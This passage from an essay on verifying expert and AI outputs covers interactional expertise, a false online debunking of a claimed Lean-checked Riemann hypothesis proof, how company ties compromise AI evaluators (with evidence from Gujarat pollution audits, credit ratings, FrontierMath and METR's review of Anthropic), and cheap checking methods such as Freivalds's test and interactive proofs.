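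Nguyen still thinks experts need watching, because those whom nobody watches can be selfish, biased or careless. He accepts Jeremy Bentham's argument that public officials need watching because power corrupts them. He thinks intrusive scrutiny is most justified when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The Horizon prosecutions met both conditions. Disclosing Fujitsu's error log would very likely have harmed the engineers' work less than secrecy harmed the subpostmasters.

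Nguyen distinguishes transparency to the public from transparency to other experts, which distorts less because experts don't have to translate their reasons for outsiders. The court created the second kind when it gave the claimants' expert access to Fujitsu's records. A board could similarly let a rival reviewer read the first reviewer's full notes instead of asking for a score. But this can't reassure someone who distrusts the whole profession, and the board still has to find a rival who understands the notes.

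### Doing the work and talking about it

A person can understand specialists without being able to do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently without being able to contribute to it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, compares interactional expertise to being fluent in a specialism's language but not its practice. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) says that peer review, committees and specialist journalism all rely on interactional expertise.

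Collins had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he thought he could make reasonable technical judgements. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how he tested this in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered. Nine more physicists in the field received both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

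According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), Collins saw this as proof that outsiders can acquire a kind of expertise, not as successful bluffing. But the test did not allow mathematical questions, and Physics World's reviewer, a physicist, thought this left out something central to the work. He argued that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

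In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. Markers gave each answer between 1 and 4 points, so the highest possible score was 32. The table gives average scores:

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
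| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The groups are tiny, so small differences mean little. But the social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone nearly the same score, while the specialists saw a clear gap. The astronomers and astrophysicists did barely better than the social scientists, although they worked alongside the gravitational-wave group. This is some evidence against the reviewer's view, but answering eight questions is different from refereeing a paper. A novice should at least not assume that a scientist can judge work in a neighbouring field.

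Collins also found that interactional expertise goes out of date. He marked the physicists down on a question about underground detectors because he thought changes in air density were the main reason to build them there. He had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem. In AI-written mathematics, where methods change much faster, a journalist's or adviser's knowledge may be outdated within months.

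Losing his sense of whom to take seriously bothered Collins most. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed for decades to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his results to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field about it and found that only he had read it. They trusted Weber so little by then that they ignored the paper, though to an outsider it looked as if it might win a Nobel prize. A novice can't tell from a paper whether specialists take its author seriously, but can ask someone who talks to them regularly.

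### The false "debunking" of the Riemann proof

Outsiders soon had to decide whom to believe about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof, someone posted on X that it had a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November, two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, the same person wrote that the code did not prove the hypothesis and linked to a preprint. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that several accounts with between 170,000 and 264,000 followers shared one of these posts. The betting site Polymarket mentioned the objection, which may have moved prediction markets a little.

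The objection was wrong. Singal, a journalist, says he has little sympathy for the AI sceptics who welcomed it, but nobody has to rely on him to know it was wrong, because the kernels' results are public.

The objection turned out to be wrong, but on the first day an outsider had good reasons to take it seriously. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and Maier notes that almost all of them are wrong. There was no paper to read. Alpöge worked for the company that made the AI, and Torres reports him saying that the timing of the announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with the company's leadership. A quick objection was also plausible, since readers had reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

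An outsider can include the poor record of earlier claims in the calculation. Suppose that only one claimed proof in 1,000 is right, so the odds start at 1 to 999. If three independent specialists, each right nine times in ten, endorsed the proof, the odds would rise to 729 to 999, a probability of only 42%, so ordinary expert agreement would not have been enough. Now suppose that a kernel accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in 1,000. One kernel's acceptance would bring the odds to about even, and acceptance by a second kernel with unrelated bugs would raise them to about 1,000 to 1. By the evening of 20 November, several kernels had accepted the proof. An outsider who knew this, and trusted the people who reported it, had much better evidence than expert agreement alone would have given.

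The posts' popularity was not evidence that they were true. Anyone can share a post without reading any Lean, and people who already believed that AI companies exaggerate would probably have shared these whether they were true or false, which makes them what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors. Like Weber's paper, the preprint was misleading because a novice can't tell a sound technical document from an unsound one by looking at it.

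Reports supporting the proof also shared sources. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) combined a Guardian story, which said experts had confirmed the claim, with the communities' own announcement. A reader who saw the news in five places might have been hearing from the same few people each time. That reader would have done better to count the people who had run the code themselves, such as Andrew Sutherland and Simon DeDeo, and the kernels that different programmers had written.

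An outsider could also have asked what exactly was supposed to be wrong. Any fault had to fall under one of Buzzard's four questions, and by 23 November the Lean and Mathlib communities had publicly answered all four. A critic who disagreed could have named the faulty definition, or extracted the false step and shown that Lean accepts it. When Kiran Gopinathan extracted such a step from July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Lean's developers released a fix an hour later, a response that any novice could appreciate.

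In December 2025, Rute warned that the Lean community was not yet equipped to handle the growing number of AI-assisted proofs. Eleven months later, the community took one day to publish a joint verdict with its reasons. If the dispute had been about a company's private code, volunteers could not have run it, and outsiders would have had to choose between the company's word and the critic's.

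## How do those who vouch for AI outputs lose their independence, and what protects it?

People who vouch for AI outputs can lose their independence, even if they never lie or take a bribe, when the company whose work they check chooses them, pays them or decides what they can see. Each of these gives them a reason to go easy on the company. Experiments in other fields have found that such ties change what professionals report. In one, auditors became much more truthful once the firms they inspected no longer chose or paid them. AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators.

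### What a reviewer gains by keeping quiet

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can subsidise them, keep out competitors and hold prices up. An industry has a few members with a lot at stake, while the cost to each voter is too small to be worth investigating. For example, when American states set weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, railways wanted low limits and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers had more of them, and where rail journeys were too long for trucks to threaten the railways much. Economists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. A company can capture the specialists who explain its AI's outputs in much the same way.

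In Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), a principal sends a supervisor to check an agent's work. For example, a hospital board might hire an outside reviewer to check an AI company's software. Tirole assumes that the supervisor doesn't always find evidence, and can hide it but not forge it, so the only possible lie is "I found nothing". The board can't distinguish this lie from an honest failure, and the company may be willing to pay the reviewer to tell it. Tirole concluded that the principal should set the supervisor's and agent's pay so that they have nothing to gain from such a deal.

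We can work out roughly what that takes. Suppose the reviewer has found a flaw. Reporting it brings a reward, r. Hiding it brings T, the most that the company can transfer to the reviewer in return for silence. But there is a probability p that someone later discovers the concealment and imposes a penalty F, so hiding the flaw is worth T − pF on average. Honesty pays at least as well as silence when r ≥ T − pF, which is the same as:

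r + pF ≥ T

Suppose the flaw is a security hole, and the company would lose $3 million if the board postponed its purchase. The company might be willing to pay almost that much for silence, but secret payments are hard to make, so suppose at most $300,000 can safely reach the reviewer. The reviewer earns the same fee whatever the report says, so r is zero. If exposure has a 10% chance and would cost the reviewer $1 million in damages and lost work, pF is $100,000. The reviewer would then make $200,000 more on average by staying silent than by reporting the flaw.

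Future contracts can influence a reviewer as a bribe would, but lawfully. Suppose the reviewer earns a $60,000 profit from a contract with the company each year. If a clean report would keep the contracts coming for five more years and a critical one would end them, the clean report is worth $300,000 to the reviewer, ignoring interest. Nobody has to offer anything. Exposure is also less likely because there is no bribe to trace, so the table assumes a 5% chance.

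| Situation | r | pF | T | Does honesty pay at least as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret payment | 0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Future contracts | 0 | $50,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Future contracts, with a 30% chance of exposure | 0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | Yes, just |
| The company has no say in who reviews it next | 0 | $50,000 | 0 | Yes |

The board could also raise r by paying for every flaw the reviewer reports. This works in Tirole's model because the supervisor can't forge evidence, but real reviewers can exaggerate, so a board that paid $300,000 per flaw might get a long list of flaws that don't matter.

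The chance that a dishonest reviewer is caught depends heavily on the kind of output. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean check on a published proof, so a mathematician who falsely reported that the proof had passed would very likely be caught. A reviewer who ignores a hole in a company's private code might never be caught, just as few people could contradict Fujitsu's engineers about Horizon while its records stayed secret.

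The inequality leaves out conscience and professional pride. Many reviewers would report the flaw and accept the loss, so finding that someone would gain by staying silent is not evidence that they did.

### Influence without payment

Penalties and bounties only work on people who know they are hiding something, so they may not work on reviewers who have come to see the work as the company does. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak suggested that financial regulators went easy on banks partly because they identified with bankers, looked up to them and moved in the same circles. AI safety researchers who trained together, and who move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them, could come to share assumptions in the same way.

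An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its unreleased models, its data and its staff's time, all of which the company can refuse next time. Even repeating a published result may be impossible without the company's help. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of AI output. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculates that this much output would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Few outsiders could afford to rerun such a project to see how much the AI had depended on human guidance.

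Career prospects can also weaken independence, because AI companies hire from the same small groups of specialists who could check their work. In *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, Chu (2026) complains that mathematicians have no established way to reward colleagues for digesting and reviewing other people's results. If universities don't pay for this work and AI companies do, the people who are best at it have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

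A reviewer can also depend on the company's tools. Someone who asks a company's model to look for problems in that company's work can be honest and still miss whatever the model misses. Higher penalties wouldn't help, but a second search with unrelated tools might.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with another system.

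Under the old system, auditors were probably skipping some measurements, because auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which is less than it costs to take the measurements. This happened even though the rules looked strict. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

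The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
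- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

Near the end, the agency also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
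|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 to 0.15 too low |
| Pollution | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, suspiciously many readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked too good. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

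Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them. They had the same training and certificates in both cases, so the improvement can't have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Random assignment reduces T, because a plant can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring that auditor again. The repeat readings raise p. The better fee raises F, because auditors have more to lose if they are caught and barred. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the second year's accuracy pay helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Applying them to AI calls for caution, partly because two experts may honestly disagree about whether an AI system is safe, whereas another technician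 can repeat a pollution reading within weeks.

### The same files, two employers

Experts can also disagree because of who they think they are working for. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' case files and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

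The experts used two standard tests: the Psychopathy Checklist, which requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse, and Static-99R, which mostly counts facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, which suggest a more dangerous offender. The two groups differed by up to roughly 0.85 standard deviations on the Psychopathy Checklist, depending on the file, and by at most about 0.4 on Static-99R.

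If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. A gap of 0.4 gives 61%. The employer seemed to matter more on tests that relied more on judgement.

The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the gap can't have come from each side picking sympathetic experts. In real trials lawyers do pick their experts, which could widen the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the experts hoped for more work or had started to think like members of a team. It also found only an average tendency, so it can't show that any particular expert was biased.

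For AI outputs, this suggests that we should worry more about a reviewer who judges how important a theorem is or how dangerous a model is than about one who reports a kernel's result. It also suggests hiding the client's identity where possible. The two laboratories that tested Claude's protein designs did not know which model had made each one. That protects against favouring one model over another, but not against favouring Anthropic.

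### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match.

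The agencies later rated huge numbers of securities built from American mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers can't explain all of these bad ratings. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could have made too.

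Duflo and colleagues cite two attempts to isolate the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

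But Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had concluded in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation* (2003) that concern for reputation influenced rating agencies more than conflicts of interest did. They examined about 2,000 rating changes at Moody's and Standard & Poor's to see whether bond prices fell long before downgrades, as they should if the agencies delayed bad news to please their clients.

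These findings can both be right. Covitz and Harrison studied ordinary bonds, which many companies issue, so losing one client costs an agency little. A few large banks arranged most of the mortgage securities and could take a lot of business elsewhere. T in the inequality was therefore small for ordinary bonds and large for mortgage securities. The market for evaluating advanced AI looks more like the one for mortgage securities, since only a handful of companies make the leading models.

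### Who paid for FrontierMath?

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced it in November 2024, after more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

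In January 2025 someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the contractors who worked on the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, then a graduate student at Stanford, wrote that six significant contributors had told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have special access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to much of the set, including solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train models on it. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would keep the solutions to 50 of them to itself as an independent test. Nat McAleese,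 a researcher at OpenAI, said the company downloaded the problems only long after it had finalized o3's training data.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score of 25% was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The lower result doesn't show that OpenAI's score was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

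There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch distorted its results. But contributors had lent their reputations to a test without knowing who owned it, and for a month readers couldn't take its ownership into account either. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble by refusing to sign a contract that kept its funder secret, although the funder might then have gone elsewhere. Goldfarb and colleagues, who build tests of AI judgement, publish their standards but keep their test questions private so that companies can't tune their models to them, which only works if no company owns the questions.

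### Mathematicians on the payroll

An AI company that employs mathematicians can explain its results sooner and better. After Claude's August theorem about the zeta function, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined the argument "to understand the new results", as Anthropic put it, and worked out how it related to earlier research, which few outsiders could have done so quickly.

A company's mathematicians have little power to mislead anyone about whether a formal theorem is true, because a kernel checks the proof in the same way whoever employs them. They have more influence over how important and original the theorem sounds, how much of the work the AI appears to have done, and which results are released. On these questions, an outsider's opinion should be more reassuring than an employee's. For example, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem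 had needed "a new real idea" and that the August result seemed to provide one.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raised a question about the timing of its release. Alpöge dates the main discovery to late on Sunday 15 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he then messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce", since the company was about to list its shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement ends on 16 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th, and Alpöge released the proof on the 20th.

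Critics immediately noticed the timing, which Chu called convenient "from a financial standpoint". Caixin's *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026), an opinion article, describes mathematical proofs as AI companies' most cost-effective publicity material and claims that investors had already rewarded Anthropic for this one.

Alpöge anticipated the cynical interpretation and, Maier reports, called it false in his announcement. According to the same Caixin article, he described the timing as terrible and explained that he had finished the last checks only the day before and feared complications if he waited longer. Anthropic did not respond when the Associated Press asked about his claim.

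The share price contradicts Caixin's claim about investors. The shares were down about 12% on the day of the release (Lee, 2026, *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*). By the following Tuesday they had fallen to $76, below their IPO price of $83 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*). But we can't infer anyone's intentions from the price, because a publicity campaign can fail and other news was unsettling technology shares that week.

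The order of events is slightly better evidence. If the company had wanted the proof to help it raise more money, it should have published the proof before selling the shares. It may have waited because announcing an unchecked proof during the sale would have been legally risky, because the proof wasn't ready, or because good news just after the debut seemed useful. The public facts fit all three explanations, so they don't justify accusing Alpöge of anything.

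They do show that he asked his employer before going public. If an employee instead found that a celebrated result was much less original than the company had said, the company could decide when, or whether, to disclose that. Rival companies partly offset this control. Willison quotes OpenAI's account that it started work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September, after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and another mathematician, and had a verified proof by 6 September. A competitor that fast can also find faults quickly, but only in work the first company has published.

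### METR and the redacted evidence

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually deep access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

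METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from an index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would help them choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR interpreted it well and reported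 it honestly.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and someone who worries about how fast AI is advancing might approve of it. But the same redactions could hide something embarrassing, and an outsider can't check. METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike FrontierMath's contributors, readers at least know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

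*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what an outside reader can add. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate but gave little idea of how close to two that estimate was.

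METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

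An evaluator that cared only about being invited back would have had little reason to publish such criticism, and Anthropic gave METR access again three months after the May review. Both facts suggest that METR had not been captured, but less strongly than they seem to, because we don't know what METR would have written if it hadn't needed future access. After an earlier pilot, METR warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

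Anthropic could reduce the doubt by letting a second evaluator or a government body read the redacted evidence in confidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusion. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for dangerous protein sequences. The public would still have to trust someone, but would no longer depend on a single group whose access the company controls.

### Which protections have evidence behind them?

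Bodkin and colleagues summarise several ways researchers have proposed to keep AI evaluators independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Evaluators can use its checklist to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. The standard covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but doesn't require a company to let evaluators examine its code or development process, or question its staff.

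Brundage and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. From the second level up, outside auditors would have deep access to the company for months or longer, examine its safety and security processes as well as its models, and have the authority to interview staff. That should make it harder for a company to hide a problem from an auditor, but an auditor who wants the next contract could still leave it out of the report.

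Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2026) want governments to require AI developers to use licensed private regulators, which would check that the developers comply with the rules. A private regulator that loses its licence loses its business, so F could be large. Both have relevant interests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would check, and Hadfield co-wrote the comprehension audits proposal, which also needs independent auditors.

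| Protection | Effect on the inequality | Evidence from elsewhere | Trial in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled payment, surprise repeats and pay for accuracy | Lowers T, raises p and F | Worked as a package in Gujarat | None published |
| Hiding the client's identity | Weakens loyalty to a side | Murrie's experiment suggests it would help with judgements | Some tests are blind, but nobody has measured the effect |
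| AEF-1 | May raise p by revealing conflicts | No direct test | None published |
| Assurance levels | Raise p if more people see the evidence | No direct test | None published |
| Licensed private regulators | Raise F | Certification alone failed in Gujarat | None published |

Licensing did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. They were certified, could serve a client only for a limited time and could be barred for misconduct, yet 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. If AI companies could choose among licensed regulators, the lenient ones might win the most business. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise these private regulators, with the power to withdraw their licences. This requires officials who can recognise bad verification, and Goldfarb and colleagues point out that regulators rarely have the expertise. A government could avoid part of the problem by assigning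 regulators to companies itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

Surprise repeat checks would also deter less in AI than in Gujarat. An audit team that falsified its reports on 15 plants, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, would have a 96% chance of at least one such visit (1 − 0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, an evaluator that assessed three AI companies a year would face only a 49% chance. To reach 96%, someone would have to repeat about two-thirds of its assessments, and few people are qualified to do that.

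Random assignment has the same difficulty. If only three organisations can assess a model, a company can cultivate all three before one is chosen. It also doesn't address shared training or the hope of a job at the company. An evaluation organisation could limit that last influence by barring its staff from joining a company for a year or two after they assess it, though some good candidates would then refuse evaluation work.

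There are too few leading AI companies for an experiment like Gujarat's, which needed 473 plants, but each company produces thousands of pieces of work that someone has to review. Researchers could plant known faults in AI-written code and give the same code to all the reviewers, assigning some to a client who chooses whom to rehire and others to a central pool. They could then count how many faults each group reports.

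## Can non-specialists check part of the work themselves?

Non-specialists can check an AI's output when someone has found a test that is much easier than the work. Such tests exist mainly for calculations. For other outputs, people have tried dividing the checking among specialists, having two AI systems argue, and asking another AI for help. These methods can be useful, but in experiments, people who checked an AI's answers often became more confident in them whether the answers were right or wrong.

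Suppose a company's AI has multiplied two large grids of numbers, called matrices, and the company publishes the result. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check such a product without redoing the multiplication. Here is a small case, in which C is supposed to be A times B:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
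```

The last number in C is wrong. It should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, but the checker doesn't know that. The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which gives a list r. To multiply a matrix by r, the checker multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in r and adds them up. If both coins come up heads, r is (1, 1), and the test goes like this:

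1. B times r is (5 + 6, 7 + 8), or (11, 15).
2. A times (11, 15) is (11 + 30, 33 + 60), or (41, 93).
3. C times r is (19 + 22, 43 + 51), or (41, 94).

If C were right, the last two results would agree for every r. They differ, so C is wrong. Two of the four possible tosses expose this mistake:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the mistake |
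| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the mistake |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Catches it |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Catches it |

A trial misses a mistake at most half the time, however large the matrices are. If the coin for the column of a wrong number in C is tossed last, changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the mistake, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two values. The chance that twenty trials all miss the mistake is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

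For matrices with n rows and n columns, each trial takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. If n is 10,000, twenty trials take 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion to redo the work.

The checker only has to do arithmetic and toss a coin, though in practice a computer would do both. The company must publish C before the tosses, because otherwise it could put its mistakes where the test would miss them. The twenty trials are independent because the tosses are, whereas twenty experts might all miss the same kind of mistake.

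### Questioning a prover that may lie

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of random questions. If the prover starts with a false claim, it has to keep giving false answers to stay consistent, until it gives one that the verifier can check.

Suppose both know the formula g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. The prover claims that if you work out g for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, the results add up to 10. They really add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. The verifier can catch the lie without adding them up:

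1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. The false formula gives 33, so the prover has now claimed that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 33. The true sum is 29.
3. The verifier asks for g(4, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 13y + 8, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 29, so the prover has to lie again and sends 13y + 10.
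4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 101. The verifier works out g(4, 7), gets 99, and rejects the claim.

A lie can escape detection only if, in some round, the false formula matches the true one at the verifier's random number. Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. If the verifier picks from a thousand numbers, the chance of a match is at most one in a thousand per round. With 30 variables, adding up the results directly would involve more than a billion of them, but the verifier would need only 30 rounds and would evaluate the original formula once.

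Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon used it to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

These methods need a precisely stated claim. In the last step, the verifier could catch the prover only because it had the formula for g. Nobody has a formula for "this protein is a safe medicine", so a verifier would have nothing to calculate. A precise claim can also be the wrong one. If a hospital put the wrong patients' records into B, C could still pass Freivalds's test, which checks only whether C is the product of A and B. As with proof assistants, somebody has to check that the claim is the one people care about.

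### Ruling out wrong answers

Many questions have no such test, and sometimes no single specialist knows enough to answer them. But a cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the organiser knows the right answer. Otherwise, the organiser rules out the option in that field and records whether the AI had picked it.

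Let A be the AI's accuracy and p the share of these ruled-out options that the AI had picked. If the AI is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The draw was equally likely to rule out any of them, so it hits the AI's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

p = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × p

With four options, an AI that picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time is 85% accurate (1 − 3 × 0.05).

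Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the right answer, so the estimate needs more questions. If each question has K options and the AI's accuracy is A, matching the precision of one known answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options. That is about 3.4 for the AI above, but 71 for an AI that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimates on collections of questions with known answers. The table gives averages over three runs. The combined estimates also use the correct answers to a few hundred questions (120 for GPQA).

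| Questions | Estimate from ruled-out options | Combined estimate | Accuracy on the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, many academic subjects | 75.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA, medical licensing exams | 90.6% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 63.7% | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| MATH-MC, mathematics problems | 41.1% | 44.9% | 44.2% |

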